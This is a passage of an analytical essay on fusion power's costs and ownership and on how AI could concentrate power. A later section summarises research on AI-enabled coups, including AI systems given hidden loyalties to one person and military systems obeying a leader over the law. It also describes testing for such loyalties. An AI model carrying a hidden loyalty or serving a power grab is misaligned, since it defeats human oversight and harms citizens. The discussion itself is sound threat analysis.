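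AI may help soonest by increasing running time, since control and maintenance are already active areas of research. In the earlier example, faster repairs by robots raised a plant's running time from 67% to 92%. For a plant costing $8,000 per kilowatt, that would lower the capital cost from $110 to $80 per megawatt-hour. Moderate gains can also add up. A plant that cost $4,000 per kilowatt, ran 92% of the time and was financed at 5% would have a capital cost of only about $32 per megawatt-hour.

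Interest rates are the least predictable part. If AI made plants more reliable, lenders might accept 5% instead of 7%. But if AI also caused very rapid economic growth, investors could earn high returns elsewhere and would want the same from a power plant. At 12%, the $8,000 plant running 85% of the time would need $133.

The same AI would also improve fusion's rivals, and probably sooner. Solar panels cost $6 a watt in 2000 and cost 12 cents today, according to a headline on TechSpot. Researchers can make and test a new solar cell or battery in days, and AI has worked best in other fields where feedback is that quick. Robots that could build a tokamak could also install solar panels. AI might also cut the cost of fission, whose physics is settled and whose main problem is construction. Fusion would become more competitive only if its costs fell faster than its rivals' costs, and the record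 of large plants suggests they would fall more slowly.

Fusion does have some advantages that better AI wouldn't remove. It needs little land, and it works in places with weak sunlight and in weeks without wind. *Fusion for high-value heat production* (2025) argues that fusion must offer more economic value to compete, since a technology that can't compete can't benefit anyone. Selling heat to industry is one way to add that value.

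### When "abundance" would be the right word

Fusion electricity would be hard to produce for "basically zero", in Hassabis's phrase. To keep capital costs to $10 per megawatt-hour at 7% interest and 85% running time, a plant would have to cost about $920 per kilowatt. Armstrong's group gives $1,201 for an ordinary gas plant, which has no plasma, superconductors or tritium. At 3% interest, the limit rises to about $1,460. The reactor wall would also have to last well, because the upper estimate for running costs, $26 per megawatt-hour, is too high even before capital costs.

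If the first plant cost $12,600 and the experience rate were 20%, fusion's cost would fall to $1,460 after about 800 plants. At a rate of 8%, it would take about 60 million plants, far more than the world could use. AI would then have to make the industry learn faster, or make the first plants far cheaper than anyone now expects.

Abundance could also mean a large supply, which fusion is more likely to provide than very low prices. A country could keep adding plants without running short of good sites or fuel, since deuterium and lithium are plentiful. Matching the world's electricity use in 2020 would take about 3,400 plants of one gigawatt each. If they sold electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, anyone planning a factory or a city could count on getting more at about that price.

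That would be enough for some of the benefits Hassabis describes. Desalinating a cubic metre of sea water takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 21 cents at $60 per megawatt-hour and about 4 cents at $10. Most of the remaining cost of the water is for the desalination plant and the pipes. Cheap fusion would make it somewhat cheaper to supply a dry city with water, if competition forced the owners of the fusion plants to pass on the savings.

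## Who would own fusion, and would it spread or concentrate power?

If a fusion plant could sell its electricity at a competitive price, its owner could pass the savings on to customers or keep them as profit. The effects would also differ between countries, firms and citizens. For example, a country might stop importing gas while its citizens still paid as much as before to a single supplier.

### Knowledge and parts

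Much of the knowledge needed to build a fusion plant is already public. MIT researchers published the ARC design in 2015, anyone can download the TORAX simulator, and ITER's members, home to about half the world's people, have agreed to share what they learn from building it.

Companies patent their inventions, but a patent normally lasts only 20 years from filing. Any patent filed before MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested their full-size magnet in 2021 will expire by 2041, roughly a decade before Cowley expects a commercial reactor. These patents would therefore matter most if AI made fusion commercial sooner. Unpublished know-how, such as how to wind a magnet that doesn't fail, is probably a stronger barrier, because companies can keep it secret indefinitely.

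Some fusion reactor parts have few suppliers. Commonwealth Fusion Systems buys superconducting tape from Fujikura in Japan, and only a few other firms make it in quantity. The tape's superconducting layer contains a rare-earth element such as yttrium, which China placed under export control in April 2025. But the layer is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so a modest stockpile would last a long time.

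Helion depends on chips that can switch very large currents quickly. EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026) reports that, according to the company, only overseas manufacturers make chips that perform well enough. The US government has signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million to develop them in the US, in return for a non-voting stake. That stake would be about 1% of the company at its latest valuation, so taxpayers would get a small share of any profit and no control.

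### The companies and the AI money behind them

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion, which the company says is about 30% of all the money the fusion industry has ever raised, according to World Nuclear News. Helion has raised more than $1.5 billion, so these two American companies account for about two fifths of the implied total of $13 billion. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have recently invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, so some ordinary savers own a small part of the company and would share in its profits, but they would have no say over who gets the electricity.

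Google is both an investor in Commonwealth Fusion Systems and a customer. It invested in 2021 and again in 2025, when it agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the company's first ARC plant, with an option to buy from later ones (Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google deal helps propel CFS fusion energy onto the grid*). Google didn't say how it would use the electricity (Nuclear News' *Google announces power purchase agreement with Commonwealth Fusion*, 2025), though its announcement mentioned data centres. If the plant ran 85% of the time, Google's 200 megawatts would supply about 5% of the electricity its data centres used in 2024. The chipmaker Nvidia is another investor. Eni, the Italian oil company, has agreed to buy more than $1 billion of ARC's electricity and resell it.

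Helion has even closer ties to AI. Altman is its largest individual investor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. Its other backers include SoftBank, which is also a major investor in OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (Helion, 2025). Although Helion had not yet produced net electricity, its valuation rose from $5.4 billion in January 2025 to $15.5 billion in June 2026, according to *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* (Proctor, 2026).

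Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because OpenAI and Helion were exploring a partnership. He kept his financial interest in Helion and promised to stay out of the negotiations (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). This removes only part of the conflict of interest, because a large order from OpenAI would make his Helion shares more valuable no matter who negotiated it.

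The reported terms would give OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output at first, with five gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035. If five gigawatts were 12.5% of the total, Helion, which hasn't finished a plant yet, would need to produce 40 gigawatts in 2030, the output of 800 plants the size of Orion. The figures came from a single unnamed person, and they are better evidence of how much electricity OpenAI wants than of how much Helion will supply.

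A third company, TAE Technologies, plans to merge with Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs the social network Truth Social. TAE Technologies (2025) valued the deal at more than $6 billion. Each company's shareholders would own about half of the merged firm. Trump Media's shareholders will vote on 14 December 2026, and the companies hope to merge by the end of the year (Trump Media & Technology Group, 2026). President Trump's family trust held roughly 40% of Trump Media when the companies announced the deal, so it would own about a fifth of the merged firm. Google has invested in TAE too.

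TAE needs the money. In an October interview, the Axios reporter Sara Fischer said there was doubt about whether TAE could keep going, and asked whether Trump Media's shareholders were bailing it out. Kevin McGurn, Trump Media's interim chief executive, replied that he thought it was "the opposite" (Trump Media & Technology Group's *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript*, 2026). If the merger goes ahead, it will create a conflict of interest, even if nobody acts on it, because the president's family will own part of a company that competes with Helion and others for federal support.

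### Who has bought the electricity

Large customers usually secure electricity from a new plant through a power purchase agreement. The buyer promises to pay an agreed price for the plant's output, typically for 10 to 20 years, and the developer can borrow against that income. Joule Post's *Power Purchase Agreements Now Finance 55.9 GW of Clean Power a Year* (2026) reports that four technology companies accounted for 49% of the clean-power capacity that corporate buyers contracted in 2025.

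Fusion's first contracts follow the same pattern. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from Orion, a plant that Helion is building on land leased from a public utility district in Washington state. The American energy company Constellation will handle the sale (Helion). Microsoft will have a claim on the electricity before any household does, though it will own neither the plant nor the design.

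This could still help other buyers later. German households paid heavily for early solar panels through their electricity bills, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they expanded to meet that demand. Technology companies could do the same for fusion by paying high prices for the first plants. But fusion's costs would have to fall with experience much as solar's did, and the record of large plants makes that doubtful.

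### China's programme

China's government plays a much more direct role. It aims for commercial fusion by 2050 and has invited other countries to collaborate, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). Workers have finished more than half the assembly tasks for BEST, the tokamak in Hefei, and its builders still aim to first demonstrate electricity generation in 2030 (Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use*, 2026).

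The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation leads China Fusion Energy, a company set up in 2025 with registered capital of 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion). It is now working with eight other research organisations on stronger magnets for a new machine in Shanghai, according to Yicai Global's *Nine Chinese Research Institutions Team Up to Develop 'Artificial Sun' HTS Magnets*.

Private investors are also involved. Funds linked to the delivery company Meituan and the computer maker Lenovo have backed NovaFusionX, one of the Shanghai fusion companies that have together raised nearly 18 billion yuan (Yicai Global's *Nuclear Fusion Funding in Shanghai Nears USD2.7 Billion as Industry Takes Shape*). Much of that total is probably state money, if it includes China Fusion Energy's capital.

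China wants to make every part of a fusion reactor itself. In July 2026, researchers in Hefei finished testing a 582-tonne magnet that stores three times as much energy as a comparable ITER magnet. Their director said the institute had achieved "full-chain self-reliance", from superconducting tape to finished coils (Li and Tao (2026), in *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'*). The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of China's aims than of its success.

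Two independent supply chains would be better for other countries than one. A buyer could play American and Chinese suppliers off against each other, as buyers of fission reactors sometimes do with Russia, France and South Korea. But the two governments might pressure their allies to buy from only one side.

### What fusion could do for energy importers

Every country has access to deuterium, because about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in water is deuterium. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 37 kilograms of deuterium a year and use up about 110 kilograms of lithium-6 to replace its tritium, so its owner could keep several years' supply in a small storeroom. No exporter could cut off a country's fusion fuel as quickly as Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022.

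The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that about 80% of people live in countries that import more fossil fuel than they export. Many of these countries would become more secure with fusion, particularly those with little sun or land for solar farms. Japan is an obvious candidate because it imports most of its energy and has a strong fusion industry.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems promises energy security that "doesn't depend on complex global supply chains". This is true of deuterium but of little else a fusion plant needs. Most blanket designs need lithium enriched in lithium-6, which few countries can produce, and a new plant needs tritium to start. Plants also need regular replacements for parts such as ARC's vacuum vessel, and a supplier could eventually shut a plant down by withholding them. Still, an importer would have many months to find another supplier or make the part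 itself, while a gas embargo can hurt within weeks.

### What fusion would do to energy exporters

Fusion would affect oil exporters only slowly, because it would produce electricity, and less than 3% of the world's electricity comes from oil. Most oil goes into vehicles, ships, aircraft and chemicals. Exporters would lose income as cars and factories switched to electricity, but cheap solar power and batteries could cause the same switch without fusion. Saudi Arabia burns oil in its own power stations, so building fusion plants there would initially leave it with more oil to export.

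Gas and coal exporters would feel the effect sooner than oil exporters. Gas supplies more than a fifth of the world's electricity and coal about a third, so fusion itself threatens Qatar and Indonesia more than it threatens Kuwait.

Rich oil exporters can protect themselves by buying shares in fusion companies through their sovereign wealth funds. Nigeria and Iraq have much less to invest and depend heavily on oil revenue to pay for public services. If electrification cut that revenue quickly, their citizens could lose schools and hospitals before they gained cheaper energy. Some political scientists think that less oil money would eventually make governments more accountable, since rulers who need taxes have to bargain with taxpayers, but the transition could still be dangerous.

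### Why ownership could become concentrated

Published studies estimate that a first magnetic fusion plant would cost $12,600 per kilowatt, or about $5 billion for a 400-megawatt plant. Only governments, large utilities and very rich firms can risk that much on a new technology, and they probably wouldn't sell electricity to citizens at cost unless competition or the law required it.

Plant size is another barrier for poor countries. Grid engineers usually avoid letting one unit supply more than about a tenth of a grid's capacity, because its sudden failure could black out the rest. A 400-megawatt plant like ARC therefore needs a grid of about four gigawatts, which many African countries don't have. A 50-megawatt machine like Helion's would fit a grid of half a gigawatt, so it could reach more countries if it worked, though a plant that small might cost more per kilowatt. Linking neighbouring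 countries' grids would also help.

More than 50 private companies are developing fusion, but few may remain once the technology works. Designing a reactor takes years and billions of dollars, and buyers will prefer a model that already runs. Large aircraft have similar economics, and Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the big passenger jets. AI could weaken this tendency toward concentration by making design cheaper, but the company with the first working plant would have operating data that its rivals' AI lacked.

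Cheap generation also doesn't guarantee cheap electricity for citizens. Many wholesale markets pay every generator the offer price of the most expensive plant needed at that moment. Suppose a fusion plant's owner can sell power at $40 per megawatt-hour, but the grid still needs a gas plant priced at $60. The fusion owner receives $60 too. At 400 megawatts and 85% running time, that owner makes about $60 million a year more than it needed, and customers save nothing. Their price falls only when there are enough cheap plants to keep the gas plant off much of the time.

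Data centres could delay that point by buying each new fusion plant's output as it came online, leaving the rest of the grid still needing gas. AI companies would have more electricity for their models, but household bills would hardly change. Without fusion, though, the same data centres might have bought electricity from existing plants and pushed household prices up, so fusion could help citizens even if they received none of its electricity.

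### Fission, electrification and solar power

All three earlier energy technologies spread widely in some respects and became concentrated in others.

| Technology | Countries | Firms | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | About 30 run power reactors; the US, China and France generate over half the electricity | A few exporters, led by Russia's Rosatom | Buy electricity; rarely own plants directly |
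| Electric grids | Almost all | In 1932 eight groups controlled about three quarters of the private US industry | Nearly everyone in rich countries has supply; over 600 million people elsewhere don't |
| Solar panels | Almost all use them; China has over 80% of manufacturing capacity at every main stage | Many installers, but large manufacturers mostly in China | Can own panels and generate their own electricity |

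Fission is the closest match to fusion in size and complexity. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union then supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries. Many of those countries learned nuclear physics, but far fewer built power plants, and most of those that did relied on a foreign supplier. Ukraine first tested American fuel in a Soviet-designed reactor in 2005 and stopped buying Russian fuel only in 2022. Fusion fuel wouldn't create the same dependence, but replacement vessels and blankets could.

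Atoms for Peace also helped to spread nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fusion carries a related risk, because its neutrons could turn uranium into plutonium. If a tenth of the neutrons from a one-gigawatt plasma were used this way, the plant would make about 440 kilograms a year, enough for a bomb every week by the International Atomic Energy Agency's eight-kilogram standard. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton concluded in 2012 that the danger could be much lower than with fission, provided that plants were designed for inspection. A fusion plant is too large and uses too much electricity to hide easily. It has no legitimate need for uranium, so inspectors who found any would know something was wrong. A government could still expel the inspectors and make plutonium openly, but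 it would start with none, whereas a fission plant's used fuel already contains some. Tritium poses a separate risk, because a few grams can make a fission bomb more powerful, and a plant that handles tens of kilograms a year could lose track of that much. These risks seem to be a reason to inspect fusion plants rather than avoid building them.

A technology can reach some citizens long after it becomes available, as electricity did. By the early 1930s, most American city homes had electricity but only about one farm in ten did, because private companies saw little profit in long rural lines. Farmers' cooperatives, using federal loans that began in 1935, connected most of the remaining farms within about 20 years. Better generators would have done little for farms without power lines. Many of the people without electricity today, most of whom live in sub-Saharan Africa, also lack power lines,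 so fusion alone would not reach them.

Solar power is the most encouraging case for countries that don't make the technology. China dominates manufacturing, but this hasn't led to high prices because its companies compete so fiercely that the largest together lost billions of dollars in 2024. That year Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels, according to the energy research group Ember. Households and businesses bought many of them to avoid expensive grid electricity. Once installed, a panel works for decades without its maker's help.

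Fusion would lack most of these advantages. A household can buy a single solar panel, but it couldn't buy a fusion plant small enough for a home. The manufacture of fusion plants might become as concentrated as that of solar panels without their use spreading as widely. Fusion's supporters can reply that most people already get electricity from plants they don't own, and seldom mind as long as it is cheap and reliable.

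### Whether technology shapes politics

Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* argues that some technologies favour particular forms of power. Winner claims that an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, because a society couldn't safely let many people decide when to use it. He also describes a weaker version, in which a technology suits one kind of society without requiring it. His example is solar energy, which he says many of its advocates believe fits a democratic and equal society better than coal, oil or nuclear power.

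By the strong standard, fusion requires skilled operators and central control of each plant, but not central control of a country. Winner warned that a fission economy that recycled plutonium might need heavy policing to keep the material from terrorists. A fusion plant wouldn't normally contain any plutonium, so it would give a government less reason for that kind of policing.

Technology does even less to determine ownership. A state-owned company runs France's reactors, while investors own most of those in the United States. In Finland, industrial firms and local utilities jointly own reactors and take the electricity at cost. Control is distributed very differently across these similar machines. Winner's most famous example has also been disputed. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poor and black visitors. The sociologist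 Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that buses were banned from those parkways anyway, so the law already kept them out. Laws and contracts may likewise affect who controls fusion more than the reactor's design does.

Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that the shift from coal to oil weakened ordinary people's ability to make demands. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, industrial countries depended on coal that moved from a few mines along a few railways. Miners, railway workers and dockers could stop the supply, and they used that threat to win voting rights, better pay and social insurance. Oil needed fewer workers, and companies could reroute tankers around a strike.

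Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* that coal workers won democratic rights partly because they could cut off the energy supply, and that the shift to oil weakened this power. If he is right, fusion could weaken it further. A plant's fuel for a year would arrive in one van, and robots might do most of the repairs. Citizens would have few chances to interrupt the electricity supply, while plant owners and parts makers could do so easily.

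Mitchell's argument faces good objections. Norway has a great deal of oil and a strong democracy, while Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa ran on coal. Mitchell says that coal made certain demands possible, not that it guaranteed democracy, but this makes his argument hard to test. Small numbers of workers can also sometimes have great leverage. In 1974 loyalists in Northern Ireland went on strike against a power-sharing agreement and brought down the region's government in two weeks, helped by power station workers who cut electricity output. Leverage over energy therefore doesn't always serve democracy.

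Mitchell's argument is most useful for identifying who could shut off the energy supply. For fusion, that might be a plant's few operators, the owner of its software, the only maker of its reactor vessel, or the government that licenses it. An AI that ran the plant and managed its repairs could leave fewer people with that power.

### Would abundant energy make politics less zero-sum?

Hassabis is right that abundant energy would make politics less zero-sum in one respect, because new energy can make everyone richer at once. But people and governments also care about their position relative to others.

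Suppose two rival countries each have 10 units of industrial output, and fusion raises one to 20 and the other to 12. Both are richer, but if they fear war, the second may feel less safe than before because its rival can now build far more weapons. Fusion would reduce conflict more if both countries could buy plants on similar terms.

Researchers disagree about how much conflict energy causes. The political scientist Jeff Colgan estimated in 2013 that between a quarter and a half of wars between states since 1973 were connected to oil, for example because oil revenue made an aggressive leader secure at home. Emily Meierding, in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), argues that countries rarely start major wars to seize oil, since captured fields are hard to exploit. Both can be right, because oil can contribute to a war that isn't fought to seize it. Either way, fusion would reduce these conflicts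 mainly by helping to replace oil, which would also require electric vehicles and new industrial equipment.

There is some evidence that economic growth makes citizens see politics as less of a zero-sum contest. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva found in a 2023 study that people who grew up during faster growth were less inclined to think that one group's gain must be another's loss. This supports Hassabis's view, though it is only a correlation. The finding also concerns growth that people lived through, so fusion would probably have this effect only if citizens noticed their own lives improving.

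A larger energy supply alone doesn't seem to be enough to ease political division. The United States became a net energy exporter in 2019 after years of rapid growth in oil and gas production, and its politics remained bitterly divided. Many other things changed in those years, so this is weak evidence about the effect of energy supply. But Americans still fought over immigration, religion, status and who should govern, and fusion wouldn't directly resolve those disputes.

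## Would control of the AI matter more than control of fusion?

An AI that could solve fusion might be worth far more than fusion itself, because it could presumably also design drugs, chips and weapons, or find flaws in other people's software. Whoever controlled it would have an advantage well beyond energy.

By a rough estimate, an AI that could do most jobs would compete for a market at least 20 times as large as the world electricity market. The world used about 25,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, and a company that sold all of it at $100 per megawatt-hour would take in about $2.5 trillion a year. Workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year, since labour receives a little over half of world income. The AI's owner might collect only a small part of that, because competition could push the price of AI down towards the cost of running it.

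### Does fusion need general ability?

Making fusion cheap takes better plasma control, tougher walls, a reliable supply of tritium, cheaper magnets and faster repairs. An AI that solved all of these problems would seem to need something close to general ability, which would work just as well on problems outside fusion. This argument depends mostly on the claim that fusion needs general ability. If a collection of narrow tools could do the job instead, their owners would gain little beyond a good reactor.

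The specialised models already used in fusion are evidence against the claim that control of the AI would matter more than control of fusion. The controller that prevented tearing on DIII-D can only adjust a plasma's heating and shape, so owning it gives nobody an advantage in medicine or war.

How far narrow AI tools could take fusion depends on what "solved" means. NIF achieved scientific gain without general-purpose AI, and SPARC may do so too. Engineers with good specialised models could probably reach net electricity. Cheap electricity from plants that run reliably for years is harder, because it requires solving many different kinds of problem. For some of them, such as neutron damage, there is too little data to train a specialised model. Decades of ordinary engineering might still solve them, so general-purpose AI is probably necessary only if people want cheap, reliable fusion power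 soon.

An AI's general ability also won't give its controllers a large advantage unless they can do things with it that others can't. University researchers used general-purpose models to help refute Grad's conjecture, but OpenAI and Anthropic gained no control over fusion as a result.

Fusion may be a side issue, because AI companies are trying to build generally capable AI whether or not fusion needs it. Hassabis, Patel and Erdil all expect them to succeed before the date Cowley gives for a commercial reactor. If these forecasts are roughly right, AI will have changed who holds power before fusion supplies much electricity. Those who gained power would then be well placed to own the fusion plants too.

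### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could dominate the others without attacking anyone, just by growing much faster. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Suppose a bloc of countries produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI lets its economy grow by 20% a year. If the rest of the world grows by 3%, the bloc's output passes that of all other countries combined in a little over seven years. After 15 years, it produces 77% of the world's total. The result depends heavily on how much of the new technology reaches everyone else.

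| Growth in the rest of the world | Time until the bloc passes it |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 7 years |
| 10% | 13 years |
| 15% | 26 years |
| 20% | Never |

Davidson's own argument is more radical, because he expects growth rates themselves to keep rising once an economy can manufacture its workers. He represents this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate is always k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For example, take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01. The larger one starts out growing at 2% a year and the smaller one at 1%.

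| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The formula has to fail before year 50, when it would make the larger country's output infinite, but a modest lead could become overwhelming before it fails. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

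One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so a country would need more than half of world output, not just the largest share, to leave the rest behind. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

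No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes specialised machines and materials from many places. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. Cutting off trade would hurt everyone at first. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept that, because if every country's output fell to a third, its share of world output would stay the same. This argument seems too simple, because a country that lost access to chips might also lose most of the AI that was making it grow faster.

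Davidson rightly finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would still be in other countries. An American AI could show a German manufacturer how to build advanced robots with its existing machines, and the robots would then be in Germany. AI companies would compete to sell this service. To prevent this, the US government would have to block thousands of profitable sales and leave its own citizens poorer in the short run.

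In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter says that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AIs replace the human researchers who know a company's secrets. That might protect the method for building the AI, but it wouldn't stop companies from selling what the AI designs.

Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A fusion plant would be easier to withhold than software, since it is enormous and needs replacement parts from its maker. But an excluded country could build solar farms or fission plants instead, so withholding AI would harm it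 more.

A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, against about $400 trillion elsewhere. It would need nearly nine doublings to catch up. That would take under nine months at one doubling a month, but almost nine years at one a year, the pace he first estimated for the period just after AGI. The monopoly would have to last throughout. Davidson later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves its own software very rapidly. Even then, the company would have to acquire more industrial capacity than the rest of the world combined without any government stopping it.

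### When rulers no longer need their people

Wealth and control could also become concentrated within a country, even if it never outgrows its neighbours. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in charge, for example by voting them out or rebelling. If AI did most jobs, the first reason would largely disappear and the second might weaken.

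*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a state without anyone planning it. Governments tax their citizens' work, so they have a reason to educate them. Governments also rely on soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and on officials who use their own judgement when they apply the law. Replacing any one of these people with an AI could look like a sensible saving, and a country that declined might fall behind its rivals. But each replacement would make the government depend a little less on its citizens. Timothy Mitchell made a similar claim about coal miners, but this one applies to almost every occupation.

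Oil states offer the closest historical parallel, because their governments can live off a resource instead of their people's work. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since then. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

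So rulers with an independent income sometimes share it. Eibl and Hertog argue that the Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that fear, and that a ruler who was generous under pressure can stop when the pressure ends. If they are right, Oman is poor evidence that rulers would share the gains from AI.

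Norway is a better counter-example. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies did not. This is more encouraging for countries such as the United States and Britain than for China.

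Norway isn't the extreme case, though. Oil supplies about 30% of its government's revenue, so the state still needs its citizens' work for much of the rest, and needs them as soldiers and officials. Pensioners may be a better example. Most do no paid work, yet democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to grow old. Votes can therefore protect people who aren't economically useful. It is much less clear that votes would protect a whole population if hardly anyone were economically useful and AI ran the police.

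Abundance is another reason for optimism. If AI made an economy ten times larger, a 5% tax would raise as much as a 50% tax does today, so even selfish rulers could afford to be generous. Hassabis makes a similar claim about energy. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the effects of inequality, but they point out that greed and competition between states have no natural limit. People who relied on generosity would also have no way to restore it if it ended.

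Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities expensive even in a rich economy. Fusion would help by increasing the energy supply, unless data centres used most of the added energy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at, say, a fifth of jobs, workers in those jobs could keep considerable bargaining power. A long stall looks unlikely on current trends, but slow progress in robotics could have a similar effect for some years.

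### Seizing control

A small group might also use AI to take power deliberately, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who seized a country needed many people to help, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running. Those people could refuse, and coups have often failed because enough of them did. AI that could do their work would remove that safeguard.

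Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a group might get such help from AI. A head of government could openly deploy military and administrative systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone involved in building a system could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep when other organisations adopted it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, and use it for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks.

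Gradual disempowerment needs no plan and could take decades, whereas a coup might take days. A coup would also require fewer jobs to be automated. If AI had replaced enough of the army, a group could seize power while most people still had work.

The most serious objection is that capable AI does not by itself give anyone control over armed force. Armed services are cautious about handing weapons to software, and they could demand systems that refuse illegal orders. Testers could check those systems for hidden loyalties, with help from a rival company's AI. Conspirators inside an AI company would have to get past both the military and the testers before they could command any troops.

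This is a good answer to fears about a rogue executive, but it works less well against a president or prime minister, who already commands the armed forces and can choose which safeguards to apply. Competition between armies could also make countries less cautious, since one that kept a person in every decision might lose to one that didn't. Heads of government therefore seem a larger risk than companies, though a company that supplied the government's AI could matter in either case.

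Controlling fusion plants would give a group far less power than controlling the AI. The group could threaten blackouts, but the rest of the grid would still work unless fusion supplied most of the electricity, and ordinary troops could retake a power station.

### How quickly AI capability spreads

Outgrowing the rest of the world and seizing control with superior AI both require a lasting lead, but evidence from 2026 suggests that leads in AI are brief.

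Much of that evidence comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most leading open-weight models released over the past two years were two to six months behind at release, with no obvious trend.

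Other measurements are similar or longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The difference suggests that some developers of open models tune them to well-known tests, so three months probably underestimates the gap for difficult, unfamiliar work such as fusion research.

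A gap of a few months matters little at the present pace of progress. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so a model three months behind could manage tasks a little over half as long. But if AI-run research made progress ten times faster and the gap stayed at three months, the follower's tasks would be only about 1/300 as long. The gap might shrink, because followers would also have AI to help them, but nobody has evidence on that yet.

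AI is also getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year, about 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

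If the same rate applied to research, a design study that needs $1 million of AI today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. A university or a small country could then repeat work that only a large company can afford now. By 2025, models that ran on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

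Some small countries and communities are building their own models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the data. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so these are favourable examples, but they show that people can get access to AI even when companies have little commercial reason to serve them.

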